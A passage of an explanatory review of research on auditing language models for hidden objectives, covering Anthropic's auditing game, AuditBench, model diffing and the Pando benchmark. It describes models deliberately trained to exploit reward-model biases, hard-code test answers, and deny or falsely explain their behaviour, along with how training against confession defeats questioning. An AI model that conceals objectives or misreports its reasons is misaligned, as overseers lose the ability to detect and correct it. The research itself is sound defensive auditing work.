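Every successful team won by finding a document, so Marks and colleagues went back to ask how easily a plain search would have found one. About one document in 10,000 in the general text described the biases. If a share p of the documents is relevant and an auditor reads them in random order, the first relevant one turns up after 1/p documents on average, and the chance of meeting at least one among n documents is

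1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Relevant documents | Average number read | Number read for a 95% chance | Average time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (no search) | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 167 hours |
| 1 in 500 | 500 | about 1,500 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 7 | 7 | 20 | 7 minutes |

Reading at random would take one person about four working weeks. Marks and colleagues consider a search that returns 1 relevant document in 7 good enough to win the game quickly, and 1 in 500 too few. Every team except the lone researcher spent more than the eight hours it would take to read 500 documents, but an auditor who has read 300 irrelevant results cannot tell whether reading further would turn up a relevant one, and has dozens of other searches to try.

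They tested two kinds of search. Keyword search returns the documents that contain certain words. Semantic search, or search by meaning, uses a small separate model to turn each document and the query into lists of numbers, d and q, and ranks the documents by

similarity = (q·d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

which is highest when the two lists point the same way.

| What the auditor searches for | Keyword search: share of results that are relevant | Semantic search: position of the first relevant document |
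|---|---|---|
| AI in general | "AI model": 1 in 2; "concerning behavior": 1 in 27 | "AI model": 6th; the lone researcher's sentence: 20th |
| A description of a habit | "Python" with "CamelCase": 1 in 4; "movie" with "recommend": under 1 in 400 | Always using decimal places: 1st; recommending popular films: 32nd |
| The verse about the poem | "poem" with "meta": under 1 in 400 | Not found |
| An actual example of a habit | Not reported | Usually not found |

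If the lone researcher had typed his sentence into a semantic search, he would have reached a relevant document at the 20th result. Instead, he went through almost 200 SAE features. A search for the larger SAE team's list of oddities would have returned a relevant document as the first result. Both teams used SAEs to start from a piece of text and find documents on a similar subject, which a small model unrelated to the audited one could also do.

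Marks and colleagues first took the 90-minute solution as evidence that an SAE can draw out hidden knowledge, information that a model has learned but does not disclose. The search result undermines that interpretation because the search did not use the audited model. The feature may simply have responded to text about AI systems behaving badly, such as the sentence and the documents.

Search still requires an auditor to know roughly what to look for. An auditor who searches for "AI model" has guessed that the cause lies in text about AI, though most text in a training set is about something else. "Reward hack" returned 1 relevant document in 7, but only an auditor who suspected the answer would search for it. Marks and colleagues chose their queries after the game, when they knew the answer, and acknowledge that a blind auditor might not have thought of them. Queries describing the model's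 habits are a fairer test, because any auditor could write them after chatting with the model for an hour or two. These queries worked often enough that the researchers think a team could plausibly have won by noticing a few oddities and searching for them.

Clustering needs no query. The researchers had a program sort the corpus into groups of similar documents and asked a language model to name each group. None of the groups was about the invented documents when there were 200, but when there were 1,000, one was named "Research documenting systematic biases in AI reward model preferences". The researchers judged that clustering would not be enough on its own, because an auditor would have to read through 1,000 names to find this one. That seems a little harsh, since reading them would take perhaps three hours and this name stands out, although an auditor would not know in advance that 200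 groups were too few.

### Where features did better than search

Semantic search fails when the auditor has an example of the fault but no description of its cause. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), gives the example of an omelette recipe that includes chocolate. A search for similar documents returns more recipes and misses the documents that explain the chocolate, which are about reward models and don't resemble a recipe.

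An SAE can make this connection because it reads the audited model, which learned from those documents to put chocolate in recipes. Marks and colleagues ran the model on six short conversations that each showed one habit, and ranked the SAE's million features in two ways. One ranking adds up each feature's strength over all the words. The other measures how much the feature affects the odd part of the answer, C, given the rest of the conversation, P:

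effect = log p(C | P, with f set to (1 + α)f) − log p(C | P, with f set to (1 − α)f)

Here f is the feature's strength and α sets the size of the change. The effect is large and positive if strengthening the feature makes "a bit of chocolate" more likely and weakening it makes the phrase less likely. The table gives the highest rank of any reward-model feature when features are ranked by absolute effect with α = 4.

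| Habit in the conversation | Position by total strength | Position by size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate in an omelette | 18 | 5 |
| Atomic number of gold in an answer about rings | 18 | 63 |
| Compliment to the user in Chinese | 27 | 3 |
| Exclamation mark in Portuguese | 40 | 16 |
| Extra verse about the poem | 51 | 8 |
| Colour word in a Spanish story | 62 | 30 |

In every case, an auditor who read the top 63 features would have found one about reward-model biases. The extra verse matters most because the red team planned to give that behaviour to the auditors, and both kinds of search failed on it. The Chinese compliments and the last three habits in the table, except the Portuguese one, were held-out biases, so the features worked both for behaviour the red team had demonstrated and for behaviour it had not.

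The ranking by effect is less reliable than the ranking by strength. For some habits the effect had the wrong sign, meaning that strengthening the feature made the habit less likely. The researchers could not explain this. They chose the absolute value and the large α after seeing which settings worked, and they warn that the same settings may not work elsewhere. Anthropic is more confident in its summary, which describes switching the features on and off as showing that they cause the model to add chocolate. That description fits the omelette example, where the effect had the expected sign, better than the compliments example.

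In one test, the researchers recorded which features were active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across 100 ordinary questions. Of the 83 features active there more than 90% of the time, two were about reward-model biases. The test did not require the model to behave oddly. Semantic search has no equivalent test, because the marker has no meaning to search for. This is the best evidence in the study that a model's internals can expose something that outputs and search do not. It is also the easiest to doubt, because the researchers thought of looking at the marker only after they had noticed a reward-model feature that was often active there.

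Both results also come from a better SAE than the teams had. The teams trained theirs on a mixture of general text and conversations, but Marks and colleagues found after the game that training on the general text alone, including the invented documents, produced better features for reward-model biases.

### What the comparison between teams can show

The difference between 1.5 hours with SAEs and 10 without them may not be due to the tools, because the teams also differed in other ways. The lone researcher had trained the kind of SAE he used, and the total excludes the hours spent on that. He was also on a separate team because he had already won. The rest of the original SAE team needed 31 researcher-hours, three times as many as the team without SAEs. Before the game, another researcher with the same access as the SAE teams tried a prototype of the model and found nothing in nine hours.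 Results with the same tools ranged from success in 90 minutes to failure after nine hours, so the single result without SAEs cannot be distinguished from that variation.

The outside team lacked both the model's internals and the training data, so its failure does not show that auditors need internals either. The team without SAEs succeeded using the data and the model's answers. If anything, the comparison suggests that access to the data made the difference, though no team had the weights without the data. Differences between the people on the teams also complicate the results. Three of the four teams tried prefilling answers, and only two learned anything useful from it. The team without SAEs also sampled text from an empty prompt and got a few passages that mentioned the biases, but did not notice them.

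The SAE teams also depended on the training data, because they interpreted their features by reading the invented documents. The lone researcher recognised his feature by reading training data that the SAE had sorted. Training-data search and feature analysis were therefore competing methods for the same task, and without the corpus the SAE teams would have had to interpret their features using other text.

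The set-up made that job easier than it would be for a fault that arose naturally. The documents stated the cause of the behaviour outright, in the distinctive style of a language model. The red team placed them next to each other, so an auditor who found one found several. They also trained the model on them late, after its ordinary chat training, which made it more likely to repeat them. In a comment under the online version of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a reader suggested that much of the approach might fail if a model picked up a hidden behaviour during reinforcement learning, with no documents to find. Marks replied that the explicit documents were plausibly quite important to every technique the study had tried, including the ones that only question the model.

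Marks gave an example. Because the training in secrecy covered only the assistant's own answers, the researchers had asked the model to write the user's side of a conversation, or to continue a passage that described the assistant in the third person. The model revealed the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote as the user and in 11.4% when it continued the third-person passages. But it also revealed them in 2.4% of samples when given an empty prompt, and Marks expected that rate to be near zero if the documents had been part of the original training text.

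Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle help an audit, but that they would need more blind games to know whether it does in practice. Neel Nanda called auditing games one of the best ways so far to test which techniques are useful. Blind games with people are hard to repeat because each needs available auditors who don't already know the answer. This is one reason Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator in *AuditBench*.

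### The open replication

Outsiders could not examine Anthropic's model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025) and released the model and its data. They used the same invented documents, but replaced reinforcement learning with training on pairs of answers, which taught the model to prefer the answer that exploited more biases. They used the same method to train it not to confess.

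Their model was much better at concealment. An automated questioner held 100 conversations with it and got almost no confessions, even when the questioner knew the secret or could prefill answers. The invented user and the third-person passages, which had worked on Anthropic's model, also failed. All these methods had worked before the model was trained not to confess, so that training caused them to fail. The result weakens the case for questioning as an alternative to examining internals, because the team without SAEs had learned of the Oxford study from the model's own words. The case for searching the data is unaffected, since the wording of the documents does not depend on how well the model hides its secret.

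Sheshadri and colleagues then looked at the features that were most active at the start of the assistant's turn. They used Goodfire's SAE for the original Llama, which had not been trained on the invented documents. One of the top 20 features was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance when it added a country's population in brackets, wrote an unnecessary decimal place or told the user to vote. The same feature was active on the invented documents. An outside auditor with the weights but no training data could have done all of this except the check on the invented documents, so the result partly covers a case that the game did not test.

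The auditor would still have needed to recognise what the feature meant. In the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and technology, but also to machine learning text, so its usual description would have revealed little. The researchers knew which habits to look for, and the documents tied the feature to reward models. They did not run a game with blind auditors and say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped one. It is also less certain that the Llama model has the same general objective. Over its training, Anthropic's model became 11 percentage points more inclined to follow a new bias when news articles in the prompt attributed it to reward models than when they attributed it to mathematicians or other people. The Llama model showed only a small increase, with largely overlapping error ranges.

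## Automated audits of models with planted behaviours

Unlike the human teams, an AI auditor starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can test it on the same hidden behaviour as often as they like. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran an AI investigator 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools. The figures in the current, fourth version of the paper differ slightly from those in the March 2026 announcement. For example, the investigator's success rate with ordinary chat alone is 35.5% in the paper and about 37% in the announcement.

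### Fourteen habits and four ways of training them

All 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B that respond as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers gave each copy one of 14 unwanted behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in nearly every reply, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, the model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another model argues against regulation when the conversation turns to AI policy.

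The researchers planted each habit in two ways. In the first, they told a Claude model to act as PRISM-4 with the habit and trained Llama on 6,000 of the resulting conversations, half of them built around the habit and half starting from everyday messages. In the second, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents describing PRISM-4 as having the habit, much as Anthropic's red team had done with the reward-model biases.

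They then trained the models not to confess. To make the training data, an AI questioner pressed a Claude model, again playing PRISM-4 with the habit, to admit to the habit, and a filter rewrote any admission. They trained half of the models on only the rewritten conversations, using supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), using the rewritten answers as good examples and the confessions as bad ones. Before this stage, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

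### The investigator and its tools

The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, keeps a research log and a list of suspected habits. At the end it submits up to ten guesses, and the run succeeds if another language model judges that any of them matches the planted habit. The investigator can always chat with the target over several turns and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One configuration provides only these abilities, and each of the other 12 adds one tool.

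Four of the tools do not use the target model's internals. Prefilling lets the investigator write the opening of the target's reply. User sampling makes the target write the user's message instead of its own. Text completion makes it continue raw text without chat formatting. The fourth tool provides results from Petri, Anthropic's program for automated audits, which had already held about 318 conversations with each target based on 106 stock scenarios. The investigator could read summaries of the 50 strangest or most worrying conversations.

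Three more tools are "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the investigator can give it a hint about what to explore. The program then runs all the inputs on the target and returns the replies to the investigator.

The remaining five tools read or change activations. Two of them steer the target by adding a vector v to its activations at layer 40:

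x′ = x + αv

For honesty steering, v is the difference between the activations for an honest answer and those for a deceptive answer to the same prompt, and α is 0.75. For prefill steering, v is the average difference between the activations after an opening that invites a confession and those after a bland opening, and α is 1.25. Prefill steering should push the target towards the replies that prefilling draws out, but without fixing the target's first words. The investigator sees the steered and unsteered replies side by side.

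The other three tools give the investigator a readout from 50 prepared prompts:

- The SAE tool lists the most active features from Goodfire's dictionary for the original Llama. A language model first removes features that concern only syntax and discards positions whose features have no common theme.
- The activation oracle describes the activations in words, five times for each position.
- The logit lens applies the target's own final step, which turns activations into word scores, to the activations at layer 50. The tool keeps only positions where this early prediction differs greatly from the final one.

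These readouts always cover the same 50 prompts, which puts the internals-based tools at a disadvantage that has little to do with their use of internals. An investigator that begins to suspect something midway through an audit can give the scaffolded tools a hint to follow up on, but it can't ask which features are active on a text of its choice.

### What the tools added

Adding plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion to ordinary chat made no difference, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. With the helper model writing the inputs, the same techniques reached 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%, the three best results in the study. The internals-based tools helped on only one of the four groups of models:

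| Habit planted with | Trained against confession with | Average of the five internals-based tools, against chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Rewritten answers and confessions (KTO) | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Rewritten answers | Within 1 point | Modest gain |
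| Conversations | Rewritten answers and confessions (KTO) | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Each group contains 14 models, so each tool has 224 runs per group, and chance alone could easily move a success rate by three points. The gain in the top row is probably real, but the two losses could be noise. The scaffolded tools' advantage is narrower than it appears from the headline numbers. Scaffolded text completion had an overall success rate of 58.0%, but the two figures for document-trained models imply that it averaged only about 31% on the models trained with conversations. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone.

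Activation oracles and prefill steering were the best internals-based tools, each beating chat on 8 of the 14 habits in the easiest group. SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group. Honesty steering cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

The paper's main example of SAEs helping is a model with a planted opposition to AI regulation. On the easiest version of this model, the investigator found the opposition in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. The SAE features concerned AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. But the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. The last two methods don't use the model's internals, so finding the bias required neither an SAE nor access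 to internals.

None of the internals-based tools helped find contextual optimism. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the target model writes messages as the user, found it in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained one. The target wrote as people who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator then posed as one and saw the target's replies change. A readout from 50 general prompts probably had little chance of finding this behaviour, since it depends on who the user is.

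The scoring is lenient because an investigator who guesses right on the tenth try isn't penalised for the nine wrong guesses. Liu and Yang's audit of the stroke models showed that an AI auditor can report many false leads, and in a real audit someone would have to check each one. The benchmark also has no training-data search, the method that determined the outcome of the game between the human teams, so it shows what an outside auditor could do with access to the model but not its training data.

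### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator by running it on a fixed set of inputs. They told a language model what the planted behaviour was and asked it whether each output revealed that behaviour or clearly pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this test helped the investigator little. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it, all of which apply to both black-box tools and tools that read internals.

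The investigator often neglected good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. On the document-trained models whose habits the scaffolded version reliably exposed, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. When it used prefilling, it often chose openings that the target would probably have written anyway, which reveal nothing new.

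Some tools also misled the investigator. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those that did not, and half of the runs with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Most of Petri's stock scenarios concern opportunities for sabotage, which few of the planted habits involve. Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they did not have. The researchers had chosen the steering strength based on how often replies gave strong evidence of the true habit while staying coherent, a measure that does not penalise false confessions. On the easiest models, Petri lowered the investigator's performance by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

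Finally, the investigator often had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model hard-codes the answers to test cases in the programs it writes. The SAE tool listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this behaviour, but the investigator attributed it to flattery.

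The gap makes it risky to judge an interpretability tool by how relevant its output looks to a researcher who already knows the answer. It also means AuditBench tests Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as the tools. The researchers expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as investigators improve, and a stronger model might have got more from the same feature lists. A stronger model would also help the black-box tools, so it isn't clear how the ranking would change.

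### Whether the result counts against interpretability

In the forum discussion of AuditBench, one reader wrote that the result was among the most pessimistic tenth of the outcomes they had expected. The researchers had trained the target models to resist questioning but had done nothing to hide what the activations contain. The reader had thought this would be slightly unfair to the black-box tools, yet the training weakened the internals-based tools about as much. They described the result as a "meaningful negative update" on using what they called top-down interpretability for audits, and were surprised that the paper did not say so. They still thought such methods were fairly likely to help detect a model with consistently bad aims, but knew of no strong evidence for this.

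Another reader agreed, but distinguished the best current tools from everything that access to internals makes possible. This reader took the result mostly as evidence against particular methods and the progress made so far, because researchers have explored only a small part of the field, but granted that it gives some reason to expect less from further attempts of the same kind. Both positions fit the data. The second is harder to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on the current tools, and it gains support only if someone produces a better tool.

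The result that surprised the first reader may have another explanation. The investigator uses a readout as a lead and follows it up by questioning the target. Training that makes the target's answers less informative can therefore lower the success rate of an internals-based tool even if the readout is as good as before. Comparing raw readouts from the same model before and after the training against confession would show which explanation is right.

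A third comment asked why chat alone succeeds so often on models trained to keep a secret. One reader gave several reasons after speaking with the researchers. The secrecy training works well on many habits but not at all on others, which raises chat's average success rate. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, and a model has trouble hiding a habit on inputs unlike those in its training.

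### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower task. They trained three families of models to know something, act on it and deny it when asked. One model writes replies consistent with the user being a woman, yet denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers tried black-box and internals-based techniques on each family and measured whether the results helped an AI auditor guess the secret.

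Prefilling techniques worked best in all three settings. Methods that used model internals did not beat prompting in any family, so the study doesn't support the idea that internal access is especially useful for uncovering hidden knowledge, although a secret that a model acts on but won't state seems like the case where it should help most. Prefilling probably works because training a model to deny something mostly changes how it starts its answer. When the auditor supplies a different start, the model can draw on the hidden knowledge in the rest of the answer.

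Kempf and colleagues found that no comparison of ordinary conversations exposed an assumption about the user similar to the gender model's, and thought that access to the model's internals plausibly could. In the secret-knowledge study, a well-chosen opening was more useful than access to internals. But the auditor in that study was looking for a secret, whereas Kempf and colleagues wanted to find out whether anything had changed at all, which is harder.

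### A fault that nobody planted

AuditBench also includes a case of real debugging, in which a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts to look for behaviours the researchers had not planted. It found that some target models continued past the end of their reply and wrote a made-up response from the user. A classifier built to detect this fault flagged 2,240 transcripts (about 20%), all but five of them from models trained with KTO.

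That pointed to the training data. In about 11% of the KTO pairs, the good example was a message from the user instead of a reply from the assistant, so training had directly rewarded the fault. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment in the paper. In the worst model, the share of replies flagged on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

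The researchers found, traced and repaired this fault by reading outputs and inspecting training data, without any interpretability tool. The fault was real rather than planted, and whether planted habits resemble real faults is a separate question. An outside auditor with only the weights could also have found the symptom by reading outputs, but could not have confirmed the cause without the training data.

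After the repair, they compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama, using one method that reads outputs and another that reads activations. Neither method showed any more invented user messages. The comparisons did reveal other side effects of the training, including made-up facts about PRISM-4 and replies that wandered off topic.

### Comparing a model with its base

When auditors have the model from before the suspect training, they can ask what changed instead of what is wrong. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before it picks one. For a token v after a text x, they compute

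Δ(v, x) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the base model

The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages of web text, or 30,000 positions in total. At each position, they record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may raise the score of "cake" slightly in a passage about football. It would almost never write the word there, but the small increase recurs at thousands of positions and puts "cake" near the top of the ranking.

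The logit method needs every token's score from both models. Ordinary chat doesn't show these scores, so an auditor needs either the weights or a provider willing to share the scores. The method doesn't need activations, unlike the Activation Difference Lens, which the researchers compared it with. The Lens averages the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text and finds the words that the average corresponds to. The researchers diluted the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text, which makes the change harder to detect. At every level of dilution, the logit method found more relevant words, and a GPT-5 investigator that saw those words gave better descriptions of the training. Two of the researchers had helped to build the Activation Difference Lens, so they probably didn't use it clumsily in the comparison.

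They also tried the method on the open copy of Anthropic's audited model, which had not revealed its biases under any kind of questioning. Without asking the model about itself, they obtained words related to at least a third of its 52 biases. "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one bias, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth, while "atomic" and the names of several metals matched the model's habit of quoting atomic numbers. Eight of the top 21 entries were forms of "AI", which fits the common theme of the biases. When they used Spanish or multilingual text instead of English web pages, colour words appeared, matching a bias that was described in the model's training data but that it was never trained to show.

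A list of words identifies topics but not behaviours. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look, but not that the model avoids nullable types, a feature of that language. An auditor who saw "math" would be unlikely to guess that the model likes to reassure people that maths is difficult. The researchers already had the full list of biases when they matched words to them, and no blind auditor attempted the matching. Kocher and colleagues' recommendation to use the method early in an audit seems about right. It would have given the human teams useful search terms within hours, and they could have found the documents they needed by keyword search.

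When a model has learned several things at once, the words get mixed together. The researchers separated them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups words that tend to rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on false claims about both cake baking and code comments, one group contained baking terms in English and Chinese and another contained mostly programming words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the synthetic training documents and were unrelated to either subject.

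*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) offers one internals-based method and one black-box method, and tests both on AuditBench. The internals-based method starts from the change in each of the model's weight matrices and splits it into simple parts of decreasing size:

W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where σ₁ is the largest of the σ values and each u and v is a direction. Keeping only the first part throws away most of the detail of the fine-tuning. If the planted habit is the main thing that the training taught, it should survive. The black-box method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the differences between the scores of the fine-tuned model and those of a reference model while it generates text. Words that the fine-tuned model favours a little, but not enough to write them, then show up in its answers.

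The internals-based method did much better than earlier techniques on document-trained models but hardly better than the baseline on conversation-trained ones, the same split as in AuditBench's own results. Adversarial decoding, a black-box method, performed as well. It also worked with a reference that had a safety prompt in place of the base model, so an auditor who can't get the base model may still be able to use it. The forum reader who expected better internals-based tools to appear was therefore partly right, since one did appear but did not outperform the new black-box method.

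*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Donoway et al., 2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by training between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on it. A model that already has a tendency towards the behaviour starts to show it more readily than one that doesn't. This separated seven AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B from the original Qwen. The method can test a suspicion but can't propose one, and Sheshadri and colleagues found testing the easier half of an audit. The auditor also needs a separate training run for each suspected behaviour. Training too many of the parameters brings out the behaviour in models without the tendency as well, and the difference disappears.

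## An experiment that controls what the model says about itself

In AuditBench and the secret-knowledge study, the best tools got the target model to reveal its habit in its own words. How well they worked depended on how much the model would reveal, which neither study varied systematically. Zhong and colleagues varied it in *Pando*, a benchmark they released in April 2026. They trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to explain them falsely, and some to give no explanation, then tested the same tools on all of them.

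The experiment was designed to rule out the elicitation confounder. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants under 25 and would say so if asked. An auditor who finds a feature for age in its activations seems to have exposed a hidden rule, but could have learned the same rule by asking the model. A study that doesn't also ask the model gives the tool credit for the whole discovery.

### The models and their hidden rules

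Each of the 720 models is a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, retrained to answer yes or no about a case with ten named fields. The question is whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Five of the fields have two possible values, such as a leather or cloth interior, and the other five are whole numbers, such as the price.

The answer follows a decision tree that tests one to four of the fields. In the paper's illustration, a model answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The other seven fields appear in every case but do not affect the answer. The researchers drew a new random tree for each model and trained 20 models for every combination of subject, number of fields in the rule and type of explanation, or 720 models in total (3 × 4 × 3 × 20).

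The researchers trained each model on 100,000 cases in about 1,000 wordings and kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new cases. The truthful models also learned to add a short reason naming the fields they had used. The models with false explanations learned to cite tests from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. For example, such a model might answer yes because of the three conditions above but write that the reason was that the user was unauthorised.

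The investigator, GPT-5.1, receives ten random cases with the model's answers, and the output of at most one tool run on the same cases. It writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other cases. The score is the share of these on which GPT-4.1's answer matches the model's, and guessing would get about 50%. To ask for the model's reasons, the researchers prefill its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it write ten more tokens.

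In their online recap, Zhong and colleagues contrast the project, which used the same ten cases for every method, with AuditBench, where the black-box methods could use many more inputs than the SAE tool.

### How much a tool could add

If an ideal predictor already has the labelled answers and the model's explanation, the bound in the first section implies that a tool can raise the predictor's accuracy by at most √(½·I), where I is the extra information the tool's output carries about the model's decision.

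The proof starts with an ideal predictor that knows the probability η that the model will say yes and guesses the more likely answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. The tool's output changes η to η′, which can raise that accuracy by at most |η′ − η|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits |η′ − η| according to how much information the output provides about the model's answer. Averaging over all cases gives the bound.

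I is measured in nats. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries about 0.69 nats. If a tool carries 0.01 nats of extra information, the largest possible gain is √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. Simple cases come close to this limit. For example, a tool that turns a 50–50 guess into a 57–43 one carries 0.0098 nats and adds 7 points. Because of the square root, four times as much information only doubles the limit, to 14 points.

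The bound therefore allows a useful gain even from a tiny amount of information, so it rules out little unless I is close to zero.

The investigators in the experiment were not ideal, so the bound does not apply to their scores. The main experiment also makes a different comparison from the formula's, because each investigator receives either the model's explanation or a tool's output, not both. The results show which is more useful alone, but not how much the tool would add for someone who had already asked the model.

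### Results with true, false and missing explanations

The table gives the average accuracy over 240 models in each condition, in percent. The margins of error are about two points either way.

| What the investigator has besides the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
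| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking for their reasons worked best, gaining 8.8 points over having no tool. Relevance patching, a refined form of gradient attribution, gained 6.4 points. Without asking as a baseline, that gain would have looked like a clear success for reading internals.

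When the models gave false reasons or none, relevance patching did best, beating no tool by 3.7 to 4.7 points. False reasons lowered accuracy by only about two points, probably because the ten answers were still correct and could contradict them. But they did bias the investigator towards fields from the false rule, which it named 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Investigators with other tools showed no significant bias.

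An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model's explanations are true. On these figures, asking the model for its reasons would be the better single method only if those reasons were more than 70% likely to be true. Relevance patching is the safer choice because its accuracy hardly varies across the three conditions.

SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another on the way to the answer, scored at most half a point above the no-tool baseline. The paper describes all the other internals-based methods as within about one point of the baseline, but circuit tracing was 1.7 points below it on the models without explanations and 2.3 points below on the truthful ones.

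A method that used neither a tool nor a language model generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten answers, and let the rest vote on each new case. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations, 76.3% on those with truthful explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones. In all three groups it beat GPT-5.1 given the same ten answers, so GPT-5.1 was not making full use of them. Relevance patching beat the voting method by 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points. Some of relevance patching's apparent gain may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 use evidence it already had.

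The voting method has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know that. Zhong and colleagues' code repository also lists gradients as the tool for this method, although the method as described in the paper needs only the labelled cases.

### How gradient attribution scores a field

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it processes them. Gradient attribution takes Δ, the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", and finds its gradient with respect to every embedding in one backward pass through the network. The score for a token is the length of its list of gradients, and the score for a field is the sum over its tokens:

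score of a field = Σₜ ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

Here eₜ is the embedding of token t. If a field has two tokens with gradients (3, 4) and (0, 2), the gradients have lengths 5 and 2, and the field's score is 5 + 2 = 7.

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can be misleading in a deep network, where larger changes may have quite different effects. A more reliable method is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a second input, copy one component's activations from that run into the original run, and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

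effect ≈ (activation in the second run − activation in the original run) · gradient

Relevance patching keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from a modified backward pass. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) treat some parts of the network as constants during that pass, including the weights that set how much attention each word gets. They also split the credit when two quantities are multiplied. For 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each input by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. Relevance patching credits each with 3, so the total equals the output.

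They checked both approximations against activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to Mary", where the model has to work out who received the object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Their abstract features this example, but relevance patching also did better across the eight models they tested.

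Zhong and colleagues apply the modified backward pass to the input tokens and add up the scores for each field. Their measurements on the car models show why this works better than plain gradients. With plain gradients, the price scored 45.6 on average when the rule ignored it, and the colour scored 25.8 when the rule used it, so an investigator comparing the two would often choose the wrong field. With relevance patching, these averages were 7.3 and 10.0, and across all ten fields, every average for a field the rule used was higher than every average for a field it ignored.

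Individual cases are less reliable than these averages. One model recommended any car that got 32 miles per gallon or less. Relevance patching usually gave fuel economy the highest score by a wide margin in the cases the model rejected, but it scored price highest in two that the model approved. Fuel economy still had clearly the highest average score over the ten cases, and GPT-5.1 wrote down the correct rule.

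### Fields that are present and fields that matter

SAEs and the logit lens also read the model's activations, but they hardly helped. The researchers attribute this to the tools mostly showing what the input is about. For example, a car's price is in the activations whether or not the rule uses it. Gradient attribution estimates how the answer would change if the input changed, which is much closer to what the investigator needs to know.

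To test this, they turned each tool's output into a score for each two-valued field of the car models. For SAEs, the score was the sum of the strengths of the features whose descriptions mention the field. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depends on which field is being scored, and how much additional variation depends on whether the model's rule uses that field.

| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
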